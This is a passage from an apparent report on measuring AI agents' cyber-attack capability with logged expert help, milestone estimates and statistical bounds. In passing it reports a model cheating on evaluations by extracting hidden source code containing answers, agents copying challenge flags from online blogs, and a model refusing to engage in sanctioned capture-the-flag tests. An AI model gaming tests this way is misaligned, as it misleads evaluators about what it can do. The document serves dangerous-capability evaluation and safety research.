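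The time an expert spends on live help depends on how closely they watch. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges unsolved. If each run took four hours, watching one full attempt at each of the 140 would take an expert 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. Checking in for ten minutes per run would take 23 hours. Ten minutes is roughly the most that operators spent approving an exploit in the 2025 espionage campaign, but it is probably too short here, because approving finished work is quicker than finding out why an agent is stuck. Even at 40 minutes per run, the total would be under 100 hours.

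The hardest objection to answer is that more computing power can replace the helper. In the ten-step task, the agent that usually misses the waiting program finishes 0.8% of its runs alone and 39% with one line of help. Evaluators who ran it alone 63 times would have the same 39% chance of seeing at least one success. They can make 63 attempts on a practice network, but an attacker on a defended network might get only one or two before someone noticed. Extra runs can therefore show that the agent is able to finish, but not how often it would. They don't help if the agent has no chance of clearing the step alone.

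A second model may also replace some helpers, but it would need to see more than the agent does. If it read only the output of the same faulty command tool, it would miss the login program's prompt just as the agent did, but a model that could see the whole screen might notice it. Attackers already use models to check other models' findings, as the hacktivist did with sub-agents. As this becomes common, a test with a strong second model in the harness will come closer to what real attackers do, and the reason to include a human helper will be the obstacles that both models miss.

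### Positions between never and always

Evaluators can allow expert help but limit the amount. They would have to set the limit before the test, because otherwise they could keep adding help until the result looked right. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes matching elicitation to the attacker's skill and registering that match in advance. A test for a basic attacker might use only prompts that get around a model's refusals, while a test for an expert might add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and a stronger harness. Live expert help could follow the same rule, with more interventions allowed for a more capable attacker.

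The espionage campaign suggests a limit of about five interventions. Suppose the helper clears any step that the agent fails, up to five times. The stronger agent in the ten-step example, which is weak only at step 4, would reach the file in more than 99% of runs. The weaker agent, which has a 2% chance of passing each step from step 4 on, would reach it in under 1%. With a limit of seven, the weaker agent would succeed about 76% of the time, and the test would barely separate the two. Five is also a loose estimate, because the spies mostly gave permission, while the helper here does technical work.

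Another option is to help the agent only with obstacles that the attacker would find trivial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a version of this in which evaluators turn what the attacker already knows into subtasks and give them to the agent as "contextual nudges". This keeps the agent from failing at a step the attacker could have done without AI. Evaluators can write the nudges beforehand and give every model the same ones, which removes much of the concern that results depend on which expert helped.

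Prepared nudges cannot cover a problem nobody predicted, such as a question that the command tool fails to display, so someone still has to decide during the run whether an obstacle is trivial. That depends on the attacker. Anyone who can see the screen can type "yes", but finding a hidden flaw may be routine for a professional and impossible for a beginner. A helper who wants the agent to succeed will be tempted to call every obstacle trivial, and a developer's employee may be tempted to do the opposite. It would help to have someone else, who doesn't know how the run is going, decide by asking whether a person in the attacker's class could clear the obstacle in ten minutes without the model.

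Assisted runs can also supplement autonomous ones. Evaluators first run the agent alone. If it succeeds, they have shown the danger without any dispute about who did the work, as AISI did with Zero Energy. If it fails, they bring in experts for the failed tasks and report those results separately, so that the autonomous scores stay comparable across models. Experts then spend their time only where their help could change the result. However, a developer in a hurry can skip an optional supplement and still publish the autonomous failure as evidence of safety.

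A conditional requirement would close that gap, and it fits the evidence from real attacks better than a rule for every test. If a claim covers attacks by skilled people on a chosen target, and the agent has failed alone, the developer should have to run the assisted sessions before claiming that the agent can't carry them out. If the claim is about the model acting alone, expert help would invalidate the test. Expert help also adds little when the concern is criminals who launch automated attacks on thousands of websites and exploit whichever ones are vulnerable, because a strong harness, a large budget and many repeats already come close to what they do.

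## Running a human-assisted session

An assisted session starts after the agent has tried a task alone without finishing it, and the evaluators want to know what a skilled person could add. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI's cyber team described how the institute did this. The team picked a hard cyber task and worked with the model to find out what it took to solve it. They called this task-based probing because people use "red teaming" to mean too many things. In one version, a person works on a capture-the-flag challenge and asks the model questions along the way.

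In agent-based probing, the agent does the work, and an expert can type a hint between commands. The hint takes the place of the harness's usual instruction for the agent to carry on using its best judgement.

Ghanem called the results qualitative, meaning that they give the expert a sense of how close the agent is to solving the challenge. That is useful when AISI has only a short time with a model before release, and it can show where more rigorous testing is needed. It is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because another expert might have given different hints and got further. AISI's later studies have tended to separate agents from people. In 122 range runs that AISI described in August 2026, agents built on seven models worked autonomously, though with internet access and other conditions meant to match what a capable human attacker could do. To study people, AISI commissioned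 RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, an uplift trial with 157 participants.

Evaluators can get more reliable results from a probing session if they set the rules beforehand, record every intervention, repeat the session with other helpers and then check the transcripts.

### Choosing a task that the agent fails alone

The evaluators first run the agent alone several times, with the same budget it will have in the session. An agent that fails all of ten runs may still be able to do the task alone, because one that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. If that agent then succeeds with a helper, the help may not have been the reason. Fifty failed runs would be stronger evidence, because even an agent that succeeds only 6% of the time would have a similarly small chance of failing every time.

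Evaluators also have to check that the agent tried. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It apologised hundreds of times per run, usually through the tool for submitting the flag. The pass rate did not distinguish these refusals from ordinary failures.

In 2024, METR proposed rules for sorting agent failures. Spurious failures have nothing to do with the model's underlying ability, and evaluators can remove them with a bug fix, a little extra training or a change to the harness that works for practically any task. Examples include a program that cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical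 concept. The third category, "tradeoffs", covers failures that are easy to fix in one task, but where the fix might cause trouble in others, such as an agent checking every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

During the final test, evaluators could remove spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success. They could work on real failures beforehand, using separate practice tasks, but had to let any in the final test stand. When an agent had a bad habit, such as giving up early, METR asked whether an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the same mistake kept recurring. METR also wanted a written reason for every failed run, so that an outsider could check the classification against the transcripts.

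In the ten-step task, the failure at step 4 is spurious if the command tool hides every prompt of the kind the login program displays. If the problem occurs only with one unusual login program, METR would probably have called it a tradeoff, as it did with a browsing tool that fails to show part of a particular web page. Patching the tool for one program would fit the harness to the test. In the version with the hidden flaw, the failure is real. An assisted session goes beyond METR's rules because the helper may also help with real failures, as long as the help is logged.

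METR described these rules as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Its later evaluations used the same distinction mainly to check results. In November 2025, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven faulty tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. Excluding the faulty tasks raised this model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR published both figures and warned that the procedure was highly biased because it had investigated only failures.

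By June 2026, successes had become harder to classify than failures. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. METR's current guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers wider questions, such as whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm undetected. Before an assisted session, evaluators should decide what happens if the agent cheats. The simplest rule is that the helper stops the run and records why, since a success the agent reached by reading the answer is not evidence of what the agent or the helper can do.

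### Fixing who helps, for how long and when

The helper should have the same skills as the threat actor the claim is about. They should not have written the task or seen its solution, since a real attacker wouldn't have the solution. They may see the whole screen, including anything the agent's tools fail to display, because an attacker could too.

The evaluators also set a total time for the session and a rule for when the helper may step in. *ProSoftArena* lets experts take over as soon as the agent goes seriously wrong or does something that may be impossible to undo. This suits office software, where someone wants the job done, but in a capability test it would hide whether the agent might have corrected its mistakes alone. On a cyber range, the helper can wait, because evaluators can save a copy of the network and of the agent's conversation and restore them after a destructive mistake.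 A workable rule is that the helper may act after 20 minutes without a new milestone, or when the agent asks for help, and must start with the smallest help available.

Waiting has drawbacks, though. UK AISI noticed that some models used up much of their budget on automatic prompts to continue, which cluttered their context and may have made them perform worse. An agent that has spent an hour looking for the wrong password may also be harder to help than one that has just started. Evaluators can save a copy of the run when the agent gets stuck and return to it before trying the next kind of help. This multiplies the number of runs, so it's probably best to do it only for the most important obstacles.

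### A ladder of help

The helper should start at the top of this table and move down only if the agent stays stuck. The examples come from the ten-step task.

| Help | Example | What success then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the test | Restarting a crashed server, or fixing the tool that hides questions | The agent can do the task alone, and the test caused the earlier failure |
| "Keep going" | The agent stops after step 3 to summarise its progress, and the helper tells it to continue | The agent has the skill but stops early |
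| General hint | "Check your last conclusion before you try something else" | The agent may manage alone with a better starting prompt |
| Specific hint | "The password works, and the program is waiting for an answer" | The agent can take the step but did not find the obstacle |
| Choosing among the agent's proposals | The agent lists three ways to do step 7, and the helper picks one | The agent can think of the right step but may not choose it |
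| Supplying a finished milestone | The run starts with the agent already logged in to the second machine | The agent can do the later steps, and step 4 remains untested |
| Doing a step by hand | The helper takes over at step 4, logs in and hands back control | The agent and this helper can do the task together |

Telling a model to keep going barely counts as human help, because many harnesses already do it. UK AISI's harness sent the model the message "proceed to the next step using your best judgement" whenever it produced text without using a tool. Some older models needed this constantly because they declared the task impossible, or gave the user instructions and waited. On the ten unsolved tasks that AISI scanned for such behaviour, the newest model from each developer almost never did either.

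Evaluators can test a general hint further by adding it to the starting prompt for every task and running the agent alone again. If the agent now succeeds, the result counts as an autonomous success. If the hint helps with only one task, it was probably a specific hint.

Giving an agent a finished milestone can leave it in the same place as having a person do the step by hand, but evaluators prepare the milestone once and give every agent the same starting point. A person who takes over during a run may do more than the step requires, such as leaving notes or showing the agent a method that it later copies.

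The ladder ranks help by its form, which doesn't always match how much the helper contributed. Typing "yes" by hand contributes much less than a hint that names a hidden flaw, so the log has to include the helper's exact words and actions as well as the type of help.

What a success means also depends on the claim being tested. If an agent succeeds after a person only tells it to "keep going", that disproves the claim that no novice can do the task with the model. A success has almost no bearing on that claim if a professional first found a flaw by hand.

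Evaluators can also write all the help before the test. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent and two earlier models on two small cyber ranges. In one setup, the models got only the goal and a login key. In the others, they also got either a rough plan or part of the code for a solution. None of them succeeded unaided or with the plan, even though OpenAI gave credit for a single success in 12 tries. On the larger range, the plan helped the models reliably find a login page and working credentials, but they stopped well short of the goal. With the partial code, all three solved both ranges, with a high success rate on the first try.

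Partial code gives a model much more help than a rough plan, though, and OpenAI's test couldn't measure how much of that code the models needed. A live helper could have started where the plan stopped being enough and given one hint at a time.

### A log of one session

In this hypothetical session, the agent has already failed the ten-step task in ten autonomous runs, each time at step 4. The helper is a professional security tester who has never seen the task. The session lasts up to six hours, and the helper may step in if the agent goes 20 minutes without reaching a milestone. The agent finishes step 3 after 50 minutes.

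| Time | Type of help | What the helper did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | Keep going | "Please continue." | The agent kept looking for other passwords |
| 1:30 | General hint | "Check your last conclusion before you try something else." | The agent tried the same password, saw no reply and again decided it was wrong |
| 1:50 | Specific hint | "The password works, and the program is waiting for an answer." | The agent answered and finished step 4 at 1:53 |
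| 2:41 | Choosing a proposal | Picked the second of three ways to do step 7 | The agent finished step 7 at 2:48 and reached the file at 3:40 |

The agent needed four interventions to reach the file, three of them because of the same fault in the command tool. The evaluators should now repair the tool and run the agent alone. If it has a 90% chance at every step, including step 4 once it can see the question, it will finish about 35% of its runs, and the developer can no longer claim that the model fails alone. Here the session was most useful for showing the evaluators what to fix, and they don't need to decide how much credit the helper deserves.

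The entry at 2:41 breaks the rule. The agent had finished step 6 at 2:37, so it had spent only four minutes on step 7, and the helper had also skipped the smaller kinds of help. The evaluators can restore the copy they saved at that point and let the agent continue alone ten times. If it passes step 7 in nine of those runs, the helper's choice made little difference, and counting it would make the agent look more dependent on help than it was. They should settle this before anyone calculates a score from the log.

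If the second machine were well defended, "keep going" and a general hint would probably fail again, and the helper might spend two hours finding the flaw and then do step 4 by hand. If the agent then finished steps 5 to 10 alone, that would be evidence that it could save time for a group with a specialist like the helper. If it stopped again at step 5, the evaluators would know that step 4 was not its only weakness.

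### Repeating the session and reviewing the transcripts

One session shows only what one helper managed, so the evaluators repeat it with other helpers who haven't read the earlier logs. Someone who did not help then compares each transcript with its log. UK AISI concluded that its review of transcripts would have benefited from a tighter protocol, in which reviewers record whether each feature is present and follow a set rule for choosing which transcripts to read. Assisted sessions are few enough that reviewers can read every transcript.

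Sometimes a hint contains the solution, as when a helper names the flaw in the second machine and the agent only has to exploit it. Reviewers can look for where the decisive information first appears in the transcript. If it first appears in the helper's message, the helper found it. They can also give the same hint to a much weaker model at the same point. If that model also gets through, the success probably came mostly from the hint. METR recommended something similar in 2024: applying the whole test procedure to a well-understood reference model and checking whether the score was reasonable.

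An agent can also get the solution from a source other than the helper. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity agents that found the flags for their challenges in online blogs. A reviewer who read only the helper's messages would miss this and credit the agent with solving the challenge.

Helpers who see the same task twice bring what they learned to the second run. In the example, the first helper took 40 minutes to reach the right hint. If the same person helped again, they might give that hint within a minute of the agent getting stuck, and the second run would look better although the agent had not changed. Signs of this are hints that come sooner and are more specific from run to run, or that mention things the agent hasn't reached yet. The best remedy is for each helper to see each task only once. With six helpers and six tasks, this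 takes 36 sessions. To compare two models, each helper can do three tasks with one model and three with the other, arranged so that each model gets three different helpers on every task.

Help that comes too early is harder to detect, because a successful run doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) addresses this by randomizing whether the agent gets help at each point where help is possible, then comparing what follows. The method requires only the agent's inputs and outputs, so outside evaluators can use it without access to the model's internals. In the ten-step task, the specific hint at step 4 would make a large difference, and the choice at step 7 would make almost none.

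The paper also points out that the effect of one intervention depends on the help that comes later. If evaluators look only at whether the agent reached the file, the hint at step 4 might seem useless, because an agent that gets past step 4 may fail at step 7 without another hint. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also comparing how many milestones the agent reached. But a session with real experts produces few runs, so random assignment will probably be practical only at the one or two points that matter most.

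Unrecorded help does the most damage, because nobody can correct for it later. In February 2026, OpenAI entered First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics whose rules barred human mathematical input. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts, had asked the model to expand or clarify proofs after feedback from experts, and had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. It acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. This disclosure is better than none, but it doesn't show which proofs got which help. According to Scientific American, several outside entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. In the same article, Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up the test, asked how anyone can tell the human contribution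 from the AI's once people are involved.

For a later round of First Proof, the researchers ran every query themselves without knowing which AI system they were using, Harvard FAS reported. That works for a test that forbids help, but an assisted session requires a helper, so the evaluators need a channel that records everything. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used a purpose-built chat assistant during a live contest, which let the researchers study 2,299 messages to see whether the person or the AI was directing the next step.

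If an assisted session sends all help through one such channel, a simple program can compare the human messages in the transcript with the log and flag any that the log is missing. The program can't detect help given outside the channel. Someone who improves the starting prompt after watching a failed run, or who discards a bad run and keeps a good one, has also helped the agent, so the log has to list every change between runs and every run the evaluators discarded.

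## Measuring how much help the agent needed

The log of an assisted session lists the help an agent got, but not how close the agent was to succeeding without it. For an inability claim, evaluators would like to turn the log into a number, such as the chance that the agent finishes the task alone. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate that chance when an agent almost never succeeds. In expert best-of-N, an expert chooses among steps that the model proposes, and the evaluators convert the choices into a probability. In the milestone method, they test each part of the task separately and multiply the results. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tried both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, on tasks where they could also measure the true success rate. Both methods underestimated it, and expert best-of-N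 was much worse.

### From an expert's choices to a probability

In expert best-of-N, the model writes N proposals for its next step instead of one. The evaluators sort them by the probability the model assigned to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and picks the first proposal that looks like progress, and the agent carries it out. The process then repeats for the next step. The expert never writes a step, so everything the agent does is something the model could have done alone.

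The position *i* of the chosen proposal in the model's ranking measures how much the expert helped. An expert who takes the top proposal gives little guidance, while one who takes the fifth has rejected four that the model ranked higher. A choice at position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i*+1)) bits of help.

The formula comes from information theory, in which picking out an item that had probability *p* takes −log₂(*p*) bits. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the expert's choice would be at position *i* with probability 1/(*i*(*i*+1)), or 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 because each equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i*+1), so all terms in the sum cancel except the first 1. Halving the probability at each position (1/2, 1/4, 1/8) would also give a total of 1 but would penalize a good idea far down the list much more, giving the tenth proposal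 a probability of 1 in 1,024 instead of 1 in 110.

To estimate the chance that the agent succeeds alone, the evaluators multiply these probabilities over all the steps:

P(success) ≈ 1/(*i*₁(*i*₁+1)) × 1/(*i*₂(*i*₂+1)) × … × 1/(*i*ₖ(*i*ₖ+1))

Suppose a task takes five steps, and the expert picks the proposals at positions 1, 1, 3, 2 and 5.

| Step | Position chosen | Probability | Bits of help |
|---|---|---|---|
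| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/30 | 4.9 |
| Whole task | | 1/8,640 | 13.1 |

The estimate is that the agent would finish this task alone about once in 8,640 runs.

### Why the estimate comes out too low

Choosing the top proposal still counts as one bit of help, even if every proposal on the list would have worked. After ten such steps, an agent that would always succeed has an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

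One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks came close to this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on for eight submissions. It succeeded without help in 96% of runs, but its estimated chance of success under expert best-of-N was only 0.4%. Eight top choices in a row would give the same estimate (1 in 256).

The estimates were below the true success rate on all ten tasks. For each task, the researchers ran three expert sessions with 16 proposals per step and compared them with 100 autonomous runs. They left failed sessions out of the average, since a probability of zero would mean infinitely many bits. This raised the estimates, but they were still too low. The method also ranked tasks badly. On a task about quantities of freon, GPT-4o succeeded 91% of the time, but the estimate was 0.2%. On a small programming task, GPT-3.5 Turbo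 succeeded 3% of the time, and the estimate was 0.8%.

Højmark and colleagues show that no formula for converting bits into success rates can fix this. Someone could keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task with a low bit count. Each step adds at least a bit but hardly changes the success rate. Eventually the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so the same number of bits corresponds to two very different success rates.

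### Correcting for the expert's influence

Importance sampling is a standard statistical correction for a sample that someone has tilted towards the interesting cases. If doctors are 1% of a town's residents but 20% of a pollster's sample, the pollster estimates what the whole town thinks by counting each doctor's answer at a twentieth of its normal weight. An expert who keeps choosing good steps also tilts the sample, because useful steps come up more often than they would if the agent worked alone.

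The correct weight for a run *x* is *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the agent takes the steps in *x* alone and *q*(*x*) is the chance that it takes them when the expert chooses. Expert best-of-N instead uses 1/(*i*(*i*+1)) at each step.

If the expert picks at random among the useful proposals and the list is long enough to contain at least one, the correct weight is *u*, the share of the model's proposals that are useful. With the expert choosing, the agent never takes a useless step, so each useful step becomes 1/*u* times as likely as before. To estimate *u*, the expert should count all the useful proposals on each list.

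In the five-step example, suppose the lists have 16 proposals each, and the expert finds 14, 16, 2, 5 and 1 useful ones. The product of the shares is about 1 in 470, which is 18 times the original estimate. Ten steps at which every proposal is useful now correctly give 100%. The correction can also lower an estimate. If the only useful proposal out of 16 is at the top of the list, the original formula gives that step 1/2, while counting the useful proposals gives 1/16.

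Counting takes more of the expert's time, because a run of 40 steps would require 640 judgements. It also leaves out runs in which the agent takes a useless step, notices and recovers. For agents that often correct their own mistakes, the corrected estimate is probably still too low.

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods that physicists use for rare events, and named weighted ensemble sampling as one candidate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text. Applied to an agent, it would work roughly like this:

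1. The evaluators start 100 runs, each with a weight of 1%.
2. They pause them and find that 4 have logged in to the second machine and 96 have not.
3. They copy the 4 promising runs at random until there are 50, and randomly cut the other 96 down to 50. The promising runs stood for 4% of the total, so the 50 copies share that 4%, at 0.08% each.
4. They let all 100 continue. If ten of the promising copies reach the file and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.08%, or 0.8%.

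The model produces every step without guidance, and the weights correct for the copying. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average no matter how evaluators group the runs, as long as they keep at least one run from each group. An expert could therefore do the grouping, and poor judgement would make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Liu and colleagues tested the method on rare unsafe text, such as toxic stories. To use it on agents, evaluators would have to copy the practice network along with each conversation.

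### Testing one milestone at a time

In the milestone method, evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and count how often it passes the next. They can set up the starting point from a human-written solution or from an earlier run that got that far. If P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁) is the chance of passing milestone *k* after passing the one before it, then

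P(success) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose evaluators start the agent 50 times at each milestone of the ten-step task. It passes nine of the steps 45 times each, but passes step 4 only once, where the login program waits for a response and the agent can't see that it has to give one. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.9⁹ × 0.02, or about 0.8%. If the evaluators ran the whole task instead, they would need about 130 runs on average to see one success. Only 1.5% of those runs would get past step 4, so they would learn almost nothing about the last six steps.

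Højmark and colleagues proved that if evaluators do as many runs at each milestone as they would have done of the whole task, the product never varies more from test to test than the direct estimate does. Here most of the remaining uncertainty comes from step 4, where the agent passed once in 50 runs and could easily have passed zero times or twice. If the evaluators moved about 350 of their 500 runs to step 4, the typical error would fall from about 100% of the estimate to about 45%.

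To check the method, the researchers chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the one before. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the true success rate was inside the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the interval on seven tasks and inside it on the other three. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

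| Task | True success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper end of the interval | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freon quantities | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Food sales data | 95% | 77% | 84% | 5.5% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5% |
| Time to run to the Moon | 25% | 18% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Changing a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

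Milestones describe one route to the goal, but agents find others. In the ten-step task, an agent that found a backup of the protected file on the first neglected machine wouldn't need step 4. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow with more complex tasks, which usually have more routes. The models they used are now very old, but better models wouldn't remove this problem and might make it worse, because they find more routes.

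When evaluators claim that a model is unable to do something, underestimating its success rate is the more dangerous error because it can make a dangerous model look safe, while overestimating it only leads to unnecessary safeguards. Under the 20% limit used earlier in this report, expert best-of-N would have cleared the models on all ten tasks, though they succeeded more than 20% of the time on nine of them. The milestone method would have wrongly cleared them on one task, the run to the Moon, and only if the evaluators ignored the interval.

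Prepared starting points can also make the estimate too high. The main example in *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a coding agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time, but it might manage only 10%, perhaps because its earlier changes interfered with later ones. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of linked software bugs, on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. They propose publishing the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed one, which is about 1.4 for the four repairs. Overestimating is the safer error when claiming that an agent lacks a capability, but evaluators can't count on it to cancel the error from missing routes.

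If evaluators only want to show progress, they can add up milestones instead of multiplying them. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes checkpoints from published solutions to hacking challenges and gives an agent one point for each one it reaches. AISI plots the average number of steps that models complete on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, against the tokens they use. A sum shows how far an agent got, but both agents in the ten-step example usually score three, even though a single hint would often get one of them to the file.

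### What a clean sheet can support

Sometimes the agent fails every run at every milestone, which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a clean sheet. Its example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who gave two early Gemini models a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten autonomous runs at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a single attempt at the whole task had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success.

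However, an attacker may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, using 97.5% confidence and counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. Ten failures at each of the four milestones support the 1% bound for up to 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

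The gap comes from whether the four successes must be consecutive. Forty failures in a row are still plausible if the agent has an 8.8% chance at every milestone, since 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance that any given attempt begins such a streak is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%, so the total chance after 100 attempts is still under 0.6%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven and 98% in a hundred.

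Real break-ins fall between keeping all progress after a failure and losing it all. A stolen password may still work the next day, so a failed login at step 4 doesn't undo steps 1 to 3. But if defenders notice the attempt, they may lock the attacker out completely. Evaluators have to choose the rule that fits the attacker they are worried about, and the choice greatly affects how many test runs they need. To support a claim that the risk is 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts on a four-milestone task, they would need about 1,200 failed runs if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept.

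The bound covers an attacker who guides the agent only if the guidance never raises the agent's chance of success at any step above the rate in the test. In the ten-step task, one line of help raises the chance at step 4 from 2% to nearly 100%, so even if every autonomous run failed, evaluators would not know how well the agent would do with help from an attacker who can see the screen. To cover that attacker, they would have to count failures in runs where a helper may do whatever the attacker could.

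The limit has to hold for every attacker at every point in the attack, not just on average. Suppose one operator in twenty knows a trick that gets the agent through every step, and the other nineteen always fail. A test with a new operator for every run would show a 5% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, but the chance that a random operator succeeds is 5%.

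Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that the prepared starting points are at least as easy as the situations it would reach in a real attack. The clean sheet doesn't test either assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first.

### Counting the help itself

Evaluators can also report how much help the agent received, without converting it into a probability. The previous section's hypothetical session on the ten-step task shows how much the result depends on what they count.

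| Measure | Result for the session | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of help | 2.6, for the second proposal at step 7 | The three typed hints, which had no position on a list |
| Interventions | 4 | Three of the four dealt with the same fault |
| Expert time | 220 minutes of watching, perhaps 5 of reading and typing | How long another expert would have taken |
| Helper's skill | Professional security tester | Anyone who saw the screen could have given the hint that mattered |
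| Highest rung on the ladder of help | Choosing among proposals | The agent may not have needed that choice |

The number of interventions is the easiest measure to compare between models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent finishes with at most *k* interventions. There, an intervention is a person approving a step that might break a security policy, but evaluators could count hints in the same way. Suppose a helper completes up to *k* of the steps that an agent fails in the ten-step task. The agent that is weak only at step 4 then finishes 0.8% of its runs with no help, 40% with one intervention, 78% with two and 95% with three. The weaker agent described earlier still finishes under 1% with five. Plotting the completion rate against *k* shows this difference, which a single count from one session could hide.

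Evaluators should count the help an agent needs, which may be more than it asks for. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much user involvement an agent requests to complete a task. In *ProSoftArena*, agents that could ask for help seldom did, and gained little from being able to. When people could step in on their own initiative, one of the weaker models raised its score from 6.7% to 66.7% on a set of tasks in VSCode, a code editor, and its average run fell from 44.6 steps to 12.5. If evaluators had counted only requests, that model would have seemed to need almost no help.

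*ProSoftArena* also records how many seconds a person spends operating the software. Unlike a count of hints, this time measures how much labour an attack would take. The time tends to fall as agents improve, but not always to zero. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail at a crafting task before it had to ask for help. On a harder task, the time people spent helping levelled off above zero because the agent lacked knowledge it couldn't work out alone, such as which tool to use.

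Expert time can be a misleading measure of help if evaluators count only the time that helpers spend doing the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks with AI agents. Human help got the work moving again in 76% of the 588 tasks. The help was usually extra context or clearer requirements (35.2%) or a diagnosis or change of method (34.7%). People edited the work themselves in 3.2% of cases and took over in 0.7%. Although these are recollections of ordinary work, not attacks, they suggest that most help is a few words that are quick to type but may take years of experience to think of.

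Evaluators should record the helper's skill as well as the time spent helping. The most useful figure would be the lowest skill level that was enough to get the agent past an obstacle. Evaluators can find it by starting with novices and bringing in experts only where the novices fail. If a novice can get the agent past an obstacle, that obstacle wouldn't protect anyone from a novice attacker with the same agent, however long it stopped the agent working alone.

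More help doesn't always give a better result. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) tested five levels of human involvement, from none to leading the work. When people and agents worked as equal partners, they completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving people more control brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. Evaluators who test only the highest level of help could therefore miss the agent's best performance.

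An agent needs some kinds of help only once. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, separates corrections that developers could write into the agent's reusable instructions from guidance that the agent needs on every run. In the ten-step session, the three hints at step 4 are corrections of the first kind, because an attacker could repair the tool once and never need them again. If the choice at step 7 was necessary at all, it might be necessary in every attack. An inability claim based on needing human help should count only help that the agent needs on every run.

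### Revealing the solution a little at a time

The level of help an agent needs is a more reliable measure when evaluators write the hints in advance and give every model the same ones. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method, used to prepare training data for a Chinese model that handles images and text. The developers took problems that the model kept failing, gave it stronger and stronger hints, from the key concept to the complete solution, and recorded the weakest hint that led to a correct answer.

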